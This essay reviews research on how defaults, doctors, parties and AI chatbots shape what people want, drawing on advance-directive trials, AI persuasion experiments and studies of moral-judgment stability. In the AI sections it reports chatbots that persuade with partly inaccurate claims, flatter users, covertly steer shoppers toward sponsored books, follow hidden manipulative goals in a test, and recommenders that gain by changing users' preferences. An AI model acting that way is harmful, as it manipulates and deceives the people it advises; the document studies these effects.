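In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real advance directives to patients with incurable lung and other chest diseases. One version had the boxes for comfort-oriented care already ticked, another had those for extending life ticked, and a third had none ticked. Patients could cross out any choice and make another. In *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), Halpern, Small and colleagues repeated the experiment with more patients at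 20 clinics. The table shows the percentage who chose comfort as their overall goal, among those who returned a completed form.

| | Comfort already ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension already ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (94 patients) | 77 | 61 | 43 |
| Second trial (264 patients) | 64 | 49 | 38 |

If nobody chose against a ticked box just to be contrary, then 43 percent of the patients in the first trial would have chosen comfort on either of the ticked forms, and 23 percent would have chosen it on neither. The other 34 percent would have chosen it only if it was already ticked. Choices about specific treatments followed the same pattern. For example, 54 percent refused a feeding tube when refusal was the default, compared with 26 percent when acceptance was.

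Defaults have a similar effect where comfort care is less popular. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese cancer patients, 33 percent chose comfort care when it was already ticked, compared with 16 percent when no option was ticked.

In the first trial, an investigator then phoned each patient, explained how the forms differed and what a default is, read the patient's choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 patients who had returned forms wanted to reconsider. One changed only the person who would make decisions on their behalf, and the other never sent back a new form. Yet the percentages in the table suggest that about ten patients had chosen differently than they would have on a blank form. If the ticked boxes had led them away from something they firmly wanted, we would expect some of them to have changed back.

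Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about such care, which seems right. But the phone calls don't show that the patients had come to want what the form suggested. Patients with no preference would have no reason to change their choice after learning why they had made it. Changing the form was also some trouble, since Pennsylvania law requires signatures from two witnesses or a notary, and patients would presumably have needed new ones.

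Two months later, patients in all three groups rated their satisfaction with their planning above 4.5 out of 5 on average. Like Mary, who was happy with whichever health plan was her default, they would probably have approved of either result. Giving them a blank form at that point would have been a better test.

Other evidence suggests that a default creates only a weak preference. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) had 1,706 people play either a patient or the patient's spouse. Those playing patients filled in a directive with or without comfort care as the default. Everyone then imagined that the patient would die without treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter, and decided whether to override the directive. The default made people more likely to request comfort care, but it also made the odds of a later override about 30 percent higher. Participants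 had less confidence in choices made with a default.

This might help explain why, in the second trial with real patients, the defaults changed what people wrote but not their time out of hospital, their quality of life or where they died. The role-play was imaginary, though, and the spouses in it knew when the form had a default, so they may have taken the form less seriously. Halpern wrote in *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020) that patients' choices about care "do not necessarily reflect deep-seated, well-ordered values".

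### Why people follow

People might follow advice because it tells them something new. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which parties had less influence on people who received information about the policy. This suggests that people use a party's position partly as a substitute for knowing what a policy would do.

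They might also be saving themselves the effort of thinking, but Tappin and Mckay found that getting people to think harder did not, by itself, reduce the parties' influence. Similarly, in *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, seriously ill hospital patients who were encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as those who had to answer by intuition. Thinking harder may not help much if a person has no further facts or settled wishes to think about. Saving practical effort could still matter, as with the patients who would have had to find two witnesses.

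Trust matters too. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison reports three survey experiments in which people were much less willing to follow their party after reading that lobbyists and campaign donors were behind its position. They seem to have been relying on their party to have good motives, as Ted relies on his doctor not to take money from the clinic. If they had only wanted to match their party, they would have had little reason to care about its motives.

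Some people, however, want to agree with their own side. A Republican who backs whatever Trump backs may be showing support for him without wanting the policy. Such loyalty can't explain much of the effect of the legislators' letters, which didn't mention a party. Most voters probably knew little about their legislator, since only 20 percent of those who got the letter that stated no positions had heard of theirs.

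Finally, people may come to want what an adviser recommended because they acted on it and then found reasons for doing so. Choosing between similar options makes people like the chosen one slightly more, so advice that decides the choice could have a lasting effect. None of the experiments on letters, parties or directives tested this directly. Tappin and Hewitt's results suggest that an effect can last three days without it, but a patient who spends a year at the clinic her doctor recommended has far more to justify than someone answering a survey.

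### Good advice and chosen advisers

Much of this influence may be harmless. If a doctor tells Ted that one clinic helps twice as many smokers to quit, and he then prefers that clinic, she has helped him get what he already wanted. Even a recommendation without reasons can be good evidence if the adviser knows more. But a ticked box on a directive gives a patient no new facts about her illness, and advice that hardly varies from client to client can't contain much information about what suits each of them.

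People with firm views can also resist advice. Many patients crossed out the ticked boxes, and Norwegian voters didn't automatically follow their party on begging. But people usually seek advice when they are undecided.

A further defence is that people choose whom to listen to. Ted may have thought about it and decided to leave medical questions to his doctor, which is a meta-preference about how to choose. If so, he acts on his own wishes when he follows her advice. This defence covers the Canadian investors but not the directives, since the researchers assigned those forms at random. The investors, though, seem to have chosen badly. Their advised portfolios cost them about 2.5 percent a year, 1.5 percentage points more than funds that automatically adjust their risk as the investor ages.

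Even a sensible policy of deferring to a doctor lets the doctor shape much of what a patient wants. If Ted's doctor retires and her replacement prefers the other clinic, Ted will prefer it too, even though he still chooses by deferring to his doctor.

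## How far do AI advisers shape what people want?

If Ted asks a chatbot which clinic to try, he gets advice from a system that also advises millions of other people. When a company retrains its chatbot, every user gets a new adviser on the same day, whereas a doctor's retirement changes the adviser only for her own patients. Many of the chatbot's users probably won't notice the change.

AI advisers are easier to study than doctors or legislators because researchers can give a chatbot the same instructions thousands of times and randomly assign who talks to it, what it argues for and how it argues. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026. They measured a range of outcomes, including policy opinions, support for candidates, purchases and personal decisions. A change in any of these doesn't necessarily mean that what someone wants has changed.

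### Arguing about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position. A typical version moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written.

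The researchers also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Training the model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of their training were 3.5 points apart, so a company could make its chatbot noticeably more persuasive without building a bigger one.

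Instructions to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. This suggests that many participants changed their opinion of a policy because their beliefs about it had changed, like the shopper who stops wanting fluoride toothpaste.

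Some of the new beliefs were false. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. Lying doesn't seem to explain the persuasion, since one model was no more persuasive when told to make up information. It seems more likely that a model gets more claims wrong when it makes a lot of them.

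*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, got paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's agreement with a policy, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

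| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense of whether their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

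In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, from December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to models that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment covered a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. The conversations changed which candidate people preferred and how they intended to vote, by more than television-style adverts usually do. According to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* in Science News, a model arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters towards him, and a model arguing for Harris did the same to his. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not carry over to real campaigns.

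### What remains after ten months

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. About a third of the effect on voters also lasted more than a month. That is fairly durable compared with the effect of telling Americans where Trump and Obama stood, which had halved after three days.

The study of debaters and canvassers had a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

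An average of 1.9 points could mean that almost everyone kept a small part of the change, or that one person in twenty moved 38 points and stayed there while everyone else went back to their old opinion. In the second case, the AI would have settled or replaced a few people's preferences. We can't tell from the average which happened, and the difference matters to anyone asking whether a conversation can give someone a lasting new preference.

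Conditions outside the experiments are also less favourable to persuasion. The participants were paid volunteers, and their conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than most people would choose to spend arguing about policy with a chatbot. But someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same slant many times, and these experiments don't show whether repeated small effects add up.

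Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, and others in which it talked people into them. If someone refuses a vaccine because of a false story about it and a chatbot convinces them the story is false, they still want to be healthy and are better able to act on that wish.

### Getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed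 by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Presenting facts was the best way to change opinions, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. So the AI seems to have got many people to act on a preference they already held. Similarly, if a chatbot got Ted to book an appointment at a clinic, it might be helping him act on his existing wish to quit rather than creating that wish.

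The researchers who tested the debaters also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a fundraising firm that had worked for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who spent ten minutes talking to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who spent ten minutes talking to the AI gave about 21 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate, and neither conversation had a detectable effect.

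### Following personal advice

People who ask a chatbot about their own lives usually want it to influence them at least a little. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal matter reported following the chatbot's advice. Even in the control group, which had chatted about hobbies, 59.5 percent reported following advice from the conversation. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice only from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. All of these figures are self-reported.

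The advice didn't leave people better off. Those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse right afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

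The experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot changed what anyone wanted, because it would count people as having followed the advice either way. Someone who asks how to get on better with her sister, and then rings her on Sundays as the chatbot suggested, has probably found a way to get something she already wanted. But someone who asks whether to leave a steady job may have no settled preference, and the advice may create one.

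*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were much less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice if the AI justified it badly. By contrast, when legislators wrote to their voters, a bare statement swayed the voters about as much as a long argument. Perhaps people want better reasons on moral questions, or from an adviser with no standing of its own.

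An AI adviser can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Tailored to you* cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that several AI models gave more flattering advice than people did, and that this advice affected how people felt about their relationships. In Luettgau's experiment, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice, but the researchers didn't vary the flattery, so it may not have been the cause. If Ted first mentions his wish to quit smoking, a flattering adviser will praise his resolve, but if he starts with how much he enjoys smoking, it may tell him that life is short. Either way, it would strengthen whichever of his conflicting preferences he mentioned first.

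Some people would accept being changed by good reasons but not by tricks, so the method matters as well as the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. In one condition the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another it had the same goal but instructions not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

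The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, including decisions about money. But how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. So we can't infer from the size of a change whether someone was manipulated. To apply a person's preferences about how their preferences change, we would have to look at how the AI argued.

### Coming to prefer the adviser

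The clearest evidence that AI can change a preference concerns people's preference for AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. They then randomly assigned each participant to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, so some people got the partner they hadn't chosen. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next.

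People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human.

In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to a chatbot for five minutes a day for 28 days. Over the month, their preferences about whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from people towards AI. This happened only when the conversations turned personal, so familiarity with the software is a less likely explanation.

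Unlike the ratings of policies, this measures what people want for themselves, but it may still reflect a change of belief. Before the five-minute conversations, people expected an AI to be less supportive than a human, and some may have learned that they were wrong, like the mushroom-hater who acquires the taste by eating at good restaurants. But someone could also find a chatbot more comforting than her friends and wish that she didn't. Turning to the chatbot would then be a guilty pleasure, and a study that records only which partner she prefers would not distinguish her from someone delighted with the change. We also don't know whether the preference would last through a month without the chatbot.

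### Finishing people's sentences

The people in the studies above knew they were talking to an adviser. But many email programs and word processors suggest how to finish a sentence, and those suggestions can favor one side of an issue. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported that writing with a biased assistant could shift people's opinions. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

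Some of the same researchers ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024; published in a journal in March 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. Those who got suggestions ended up almost half a point more favourable to the tests on a five-point scale. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions.

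New information can't explain the whole effect. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and that the list had less effect than the suggestions.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified food or fracking. This time the assistant used GPT-4. People who wrote with it moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people who wrote alone didn't move. The assistant therefore changed opinions that people had already expressed. We don't know how firm those opinions were. We also don't know whether the change lasted, because there was no follow-up.

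Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that about three-quarters of the people who got AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias beforehand made no difference to how much their views shifted. Warnings may work better when the AI argues openly, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation gave people some protection.

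*Reactive Writers* (2026) plausibly describes what it is like to write with such an assistant. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, so they used their own judgment at each step. But they spent their time judging the assistant's ideas, which all came from one side. Someone who sincerely agrees with three arguments for the death penalty might also have agreed with three against it. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, but this resembles what happened to the people in 1948 who heard about American reporters before communist ones.

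### Choosing what to buy

Companies have a reason to influence purchases. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and that they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks. Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024) had already shown in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* that a chatbot could shift people's choices without their noticing.

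*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with a more realistic shop. The 2,012 participants, all frequent e-book readers, browsed a real catalogue and picked a book to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored.

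The last column of the table gives the average accuracy with which participants identified the sponsored books. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book (%) | Identified the promotion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22 | 3 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 27 | 4 |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61 | 18 |
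| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56 | 35 |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and hide it | 41 | 10 |

Compared with the search page, the persuasive chatbot changed the choices of about 39 in 100 people. The labels and warning made no reliable difference. Since the sponsored books were chosen at random, they can't have been better on average than the others.

The participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead, and only about a third kept it. They were no more or less likely to keep it if the chatbot had persuaded them. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. But it could equally mean most people didn't care much which book they got, since in an earlier trial almost everyone gave up the book for $2. The chatbot was therefore influencing choices where people had little at stake, and the same methods might have less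 effect on someone choosing a car.

An assistant can also steer people by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that prefers to ask about whatever the sponsored product is good at. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a buyer cares three times as much about how quiet a vacuum cleaner is as about its suction:

| | Quietness (weight 3) | Suction (weight 1) | Total |
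|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 4 | 31 |
| Model B (sponsored) | 3 | 9 | 18 |

The buyer should get model A. But if the assistant asks only whether she wants strong suction, she will truthfully say yes, and an honest recommendation based on that answer will be model B. The part of the software that makes the recommendation doesn't need any information about the sponsor's identity.

The study shows how a shopper can end up with the wrong product even though her preferences haven't changed and nobody has lied to her. Its shoppers were simulated, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen to real ones. A buyer who had never thought about what she wanted might be affected more deeply, because a question about suction could lead her to decide that suction is what she cares about. This is Ted's problem with the two interviewers, except that here the interviewer earns a commission.

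### Systems that gain by changing their users

A recommender system, such as the software that picks the next video, may change people's preferences even if nobody has asked it to persuade them. Companies often train these systems to increase engagement, meaning how much people click, watch or come back. A system can do this by finding out what people like, or by changing what they like into something easier to supply.

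For example, suppose that a viewer clicks on 60 percent of the cooking videos she sees and 40 percent of the angry political ones. Suppose also that seeing ten political videos in a row would raise her click rate for them to 80 percent. If the system shows her 100 cooking videos, it gets 60 clicks. If it shows her 100 political ones, it gets

0.4 × 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 76

A system trained to win only the next click would show her cooking videos. Over 20 videos, this plan and the plan to change what she wants get 12 clicks each, but over any longer period changing what she wants gets more. Training a system on long-term engagement therefore gives it an incentive to change users, even though it sounds more respectful of them than training it to get immediate clicks.

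Rewarding accurate predictions creates a similar incentive. The best possible guess about whether this viewer will click is right 60 percent of the time at the start and 80 percent of the time after she has changed. Ashton and Franklin, drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that a system can get better at predicting people by making them more predictable. No one at the company has to intend this. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how a shop's system could learn by trial and error to shift customers' preferences in ways that increase sales and harm the customers.

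Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a recommender will change users' preferences before a company releases it. They train a model of how preferences develop, use it to estimate the changes a new recommender would cause, and compare these with changes they consider safe, such as those that would happen without the recommender. The method worked in simulations.

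The simulated users changed according to rules that the researchers had written, so we can't learn from the results how much a real service changes its viewers. Records from real services are hard to interpret too. If a viewer watches more political videos each month, the system may have learned what she always liked, she may have changed for her own reasons, or the system may have changed her. A company could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to different recommenders and later asking them all what they want to watch, ideally after a period away from the service.

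Researchers who study real chatbot conversations face the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives criteria for spotting conversations in which an AI may be distorting a user's values, for instance by telling them what to prioritise instead of helping them work out what they value. A transcript can show that this happened, but not what the user would otherwise have wanted, or what they want a month later.

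### Would people endorse the change?

Most of these experiments measured whether people changed, not whether they approved of the change. The book-shopping experiment came closest to measuring approval. After people had decided whether to keep their book, the researchers told them which books were sponsored and that the system had been promoting those books, then let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, but hardly changed among those who had used the search page.

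Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, since most people who had kept their book still wanted it. But many of them had not picked a sponsored book, so they had little to reconsider. If about 35 in 100 people kept their book, and 61 percent of those books were sponsored, then about 21 in 100 kept a sponsored book. If the whole drop of 5 in 100 came from this group, nearly a quarter of them gave up the book when they learned how they had come to choose it. This is a rough estimate, and some may have given up the book just because they were annoyed with the chatbot.

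Those who kept their book may have endorsed the choice, or may have had no reason to prefer another book. The same is true of the patients who learned that a box on their form had been ticked in advance. In the second writing experiment, telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased didn't move their opinions back either. They may have decided that the arguments were good, or been unable to work out what they would have thought without the assistant.

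Asking for endorsement afterwards has a further problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI should treat changing preferences, defines a measure of it:

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is everything that happened between the person and the AI, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D is how far those preferences support what happened. D would be high for a person who now prefers chatbots to friends and is glad of it. It would also be high for Pettigrew's parent, who was nudged into adopting a child and came to approve of the nudge. The paper mentions that one could require support over a period instead of at a single moment. That would exclude a passing enthusiasm, but not a lasting approval that the AI had produced.

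*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the changes in opinion that AI conversations cause with those in deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens discuss an issue at length and then give their opinions again. A chatbot's influence looks more acceptable if it moves people in the same direction as discussion does, whether or not they approve of the change themselves. This seems a sensible test for public policy, where many people's reasons bear on the same question. It would be less useful to someone deciding whether to leave her job or confide in a chatbot, because what other people conclude after discussion may have little to do with what she wants.

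## Are meta-preferences more stable than the preferences they judge?

Ashton and Franklin want recommender systems to respect users' meta-preferences. They say that these are more stable than other preferences, which can change from moment to moment. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy.

Stuart Armstrong expects meta-preferences to be less stable than the preferences they judge. He thinks people change their minds most easily about questions they have thought about least, and most people have hardly thought about how to settle conflicts between their values. Chance influences should therefore sway their views on this even more than they sway ordinary moral opinions.

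Ted could fit either description. His craving comes and goes by the hour, though he may have spent ten years wanting to be rid of it. But if someone asks whether he would rather be a person who resists pleasures or one who enjoys them without guilt, he may well make up his answer on the spot.

### What the two claims rest on

Neither claim comes with data. Armstrong reasons from how little thought people have given the matter. Ashton and Franklin cite Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), a book on how to make decisions when your values may change, but its chapter on higher-order preferences doesn't support them. Pettigrew argues there that such preferences "often change in lock-step" with first-order ones. For example, someone who prefers a child-free life may also be glad to have that preference. If she becomes a parent, she may come to prefer parenthood and be glad of that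 preference instead. Pettigrew argues from examples like this one and doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

The fast-food example also compares a long-term aim with a passing appetite. Health is an outcome, so wanting to be healthy is a first-order preference. The matching meta-preference would be a wish not to want burgers. Long-term aims probably do outlast passing appetites, but this doesn't show that meta-preferences are more stable. A lifelong love of burgers is a first-order preference, and it may easily outlast a New Year's resolution to stop wanting them.

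### What a fair test would need

A fair test would measure a preference and a meta-preference in the same people, try to influence both in the same way, and ask about both again some weeks later. It would also need a comparison group that nobody tried to influence, because people's answers vary anyway. If people answer wrongly by accident one time in ten, then 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent will give different answers on two occasions without having changed their minds.

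Whether someone switches sides on a question also depends on where they start. On a 100-point scale, a 10-point push moves one person from 45 to 55, across the midpoint, but leaves another, who goes from 80 to 90, on the same side. So if people held their meta-preferences more strongly than their preferences, they would switch sides less often on the meta-preferences even if both were equally easy to move.

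The hardest part is probably applying equal influence to both preferences. A leaflet about lung cancer bears directly on whether Ted wants a cigarette and only indirectly on whether he wants to want one. Showing people a false record of their own answers, as in the Swedish experiments on political opinions, would come closer, because the experimenter could change both recorded answers by the same number of points.

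Most people would like to change at least one of their main personality traits to some degree, according to a psychology textbook from W. W. Norton, so researchers would have plenty of wishes to test. They could ask people how outgoing they are and how outgoing they want to be, and see which answer changes less over time.

None of the studies described here meets all of these conditions, so the dispute remains open. The lottery experiments measured both levels in the same people, but they tested whether people would remove a conflict, and not how well each level withstands the same influence. Three other lines of research come closer:

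- Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order of some moral dilemmas and then asked people about general principles.
- Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed people's answers about either moral principles or concrete issues.
- Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had people judge the same medical dilemmas repeatedly for up to two weeks.

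| | Same people at both levels | Same influence at both levels | Later retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of dilemmas | Yes | Only indirectly on the principles | No |
| Reversed answers | No | Yes | No |
| Repeated dilemmas | Asked for their own rule only once | No deliberate influence | Only of the dilemmas |

All three use moral judgments as a stand-in for preferences and moral principles as a stand-in for meta-preferences. This is reasonable up to a point, because someone who endorses a principle usually wants their judgments of particular cases to follow it. But a person can think a principle is true without caring much whether their own judgments fit it.

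### The order of the dilemmas

Schwitzgebel and Cushman used two well-known dilemmas in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which will kill him. Many people accept flipping the switch, and most reject pushing the man.

The usual justification for treating the two cases differently is the doctrine of double effect. It holds that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing a death as a foreseen side effect. The man's death is the means of stopping the boxcar, while the death on the side track is a side effect of diverting it.

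People who see Push first tend to condemn it and then judge Switch almost as harshly, while people who see Switch first tend to accept it but still condemn Push. The order therefore affects how many people treat the two cases alike. Among professional philosophers, 73 percent of those who saw Push first gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of those who saw Switch first.

At the end of the questionnaire, all participants said whether killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62 percent of the philosophers who had seen Switch first said it is, compared with only 46 percent of those who had seen Push first.

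The questionnaire also included pairs of cases about moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver deserves more blame if he happens to kill someone. All the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they were asked about the doctrine of double effect. When the order of both pairs encouraged them to treat the cases in each pair differently, 70 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both orders encouraged treating the cases alike. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

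Schwitzgebel thinks many of the philosophers reached their verdicts partly because of the order and then picked a principle to justify them. Jeremy Pierce, a commenter on his post, asked what was wrong with that, since some philosophers hold that we should derive our principles from our judgments of cases. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle reached this way might still be true, but he worries that the judgments depended on something the philosophers themselves wouldn't accept as relevant.

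These results support Armstrong's conclusion but not his reason for it. The philosophers had presumably thought about the doctrine far more than most people have, yet the order of the dilemmas affected whether they favoured it and didn't affect non-philosophers in the same way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many non-philosophers didn't connect the abstract question with dilemmas they had read much earlier. If so, expertise helped the influence spread from the dilemmas to the doctrine.

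*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, describes a larger study in which the effect on the doctrine did not appear. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some saw Switch and Push, and others saw Switch and a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The order still had a large effect on judgments of the cases. Among all participants, 24 percent rated Switch and Push the same when Switch came first, and 45 percent did when it came second. With the trapdoor version, the figures were 46 and 70 percent. But 59 percent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 percent when it came second, a difference well within chance and in the opposite direction to the earlier effect.

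This is the best evidence here for Ashton and Franklin's view, because the same influence moved people's judgments of cases and left their principle alone. It isn't strong evidence, though. Going by the figures for ethicists and for the other philosophers, the order shifted the share of philosophers who treated the cases alike by roughly 14 percentage points. Suppose that philosophers who treat the cases differently are 30 points more likely to endorse the doctrine than those who treat them alike. If the order affects the principle only through the cases, it should then move endorsement by

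0.14 × 30 ≈ 4 points

The study's margin of error includes effects of up to 6 points in the expected direction, so the study could easily have missed an effect of this size.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the smaller of the two original findings. For a 19-point shift on the cases to move endorsement by 16 points, the gap between the two groups of philosophers would have to be about 84 points (16 / 0.19), which is hard to believe. Chance probably exaggerated that result. The gap between 70 and 28 percent is harder to dismiss, and the larger study didn't retest it because it left out the moral luck cases.

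The larger study also found that principles can shift in other ways. One question was whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them less personally. Among philosophers who had seen the trapdoor version, 32 percent said harming someone face to face was morally better, compared with 22 percent of those who had seen Push. Reading about a man being shoved off a bridge apparently made harming people in person seem less acceptable.

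Forty percent of the philosophers said they'd had a stable opinion on these matters before the experiment, but the order of the dilemmas affected their judgments at least as much as everyone else's. Telling participants to reflect, and making them wait 15 seconds before answering, didn't reduce the effect. So a researcher can't tell whether someone's views are stable just by asking them.

### Defending a reversed principle

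Hall and colleagues recruited 160 people in a Swedish park. Half rated their agreement with 12 general moral principles, and the other half with statements on 12 current issues. One principle was that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The matching issue was whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

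The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants turned that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to the board and revealed reversed versions of some statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read some answers aloud and explain them, including two of the reversed ones.

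Participants corrected 44 percent of the reversed principles and 50 percent of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. They accepted the rest. Across both groups, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

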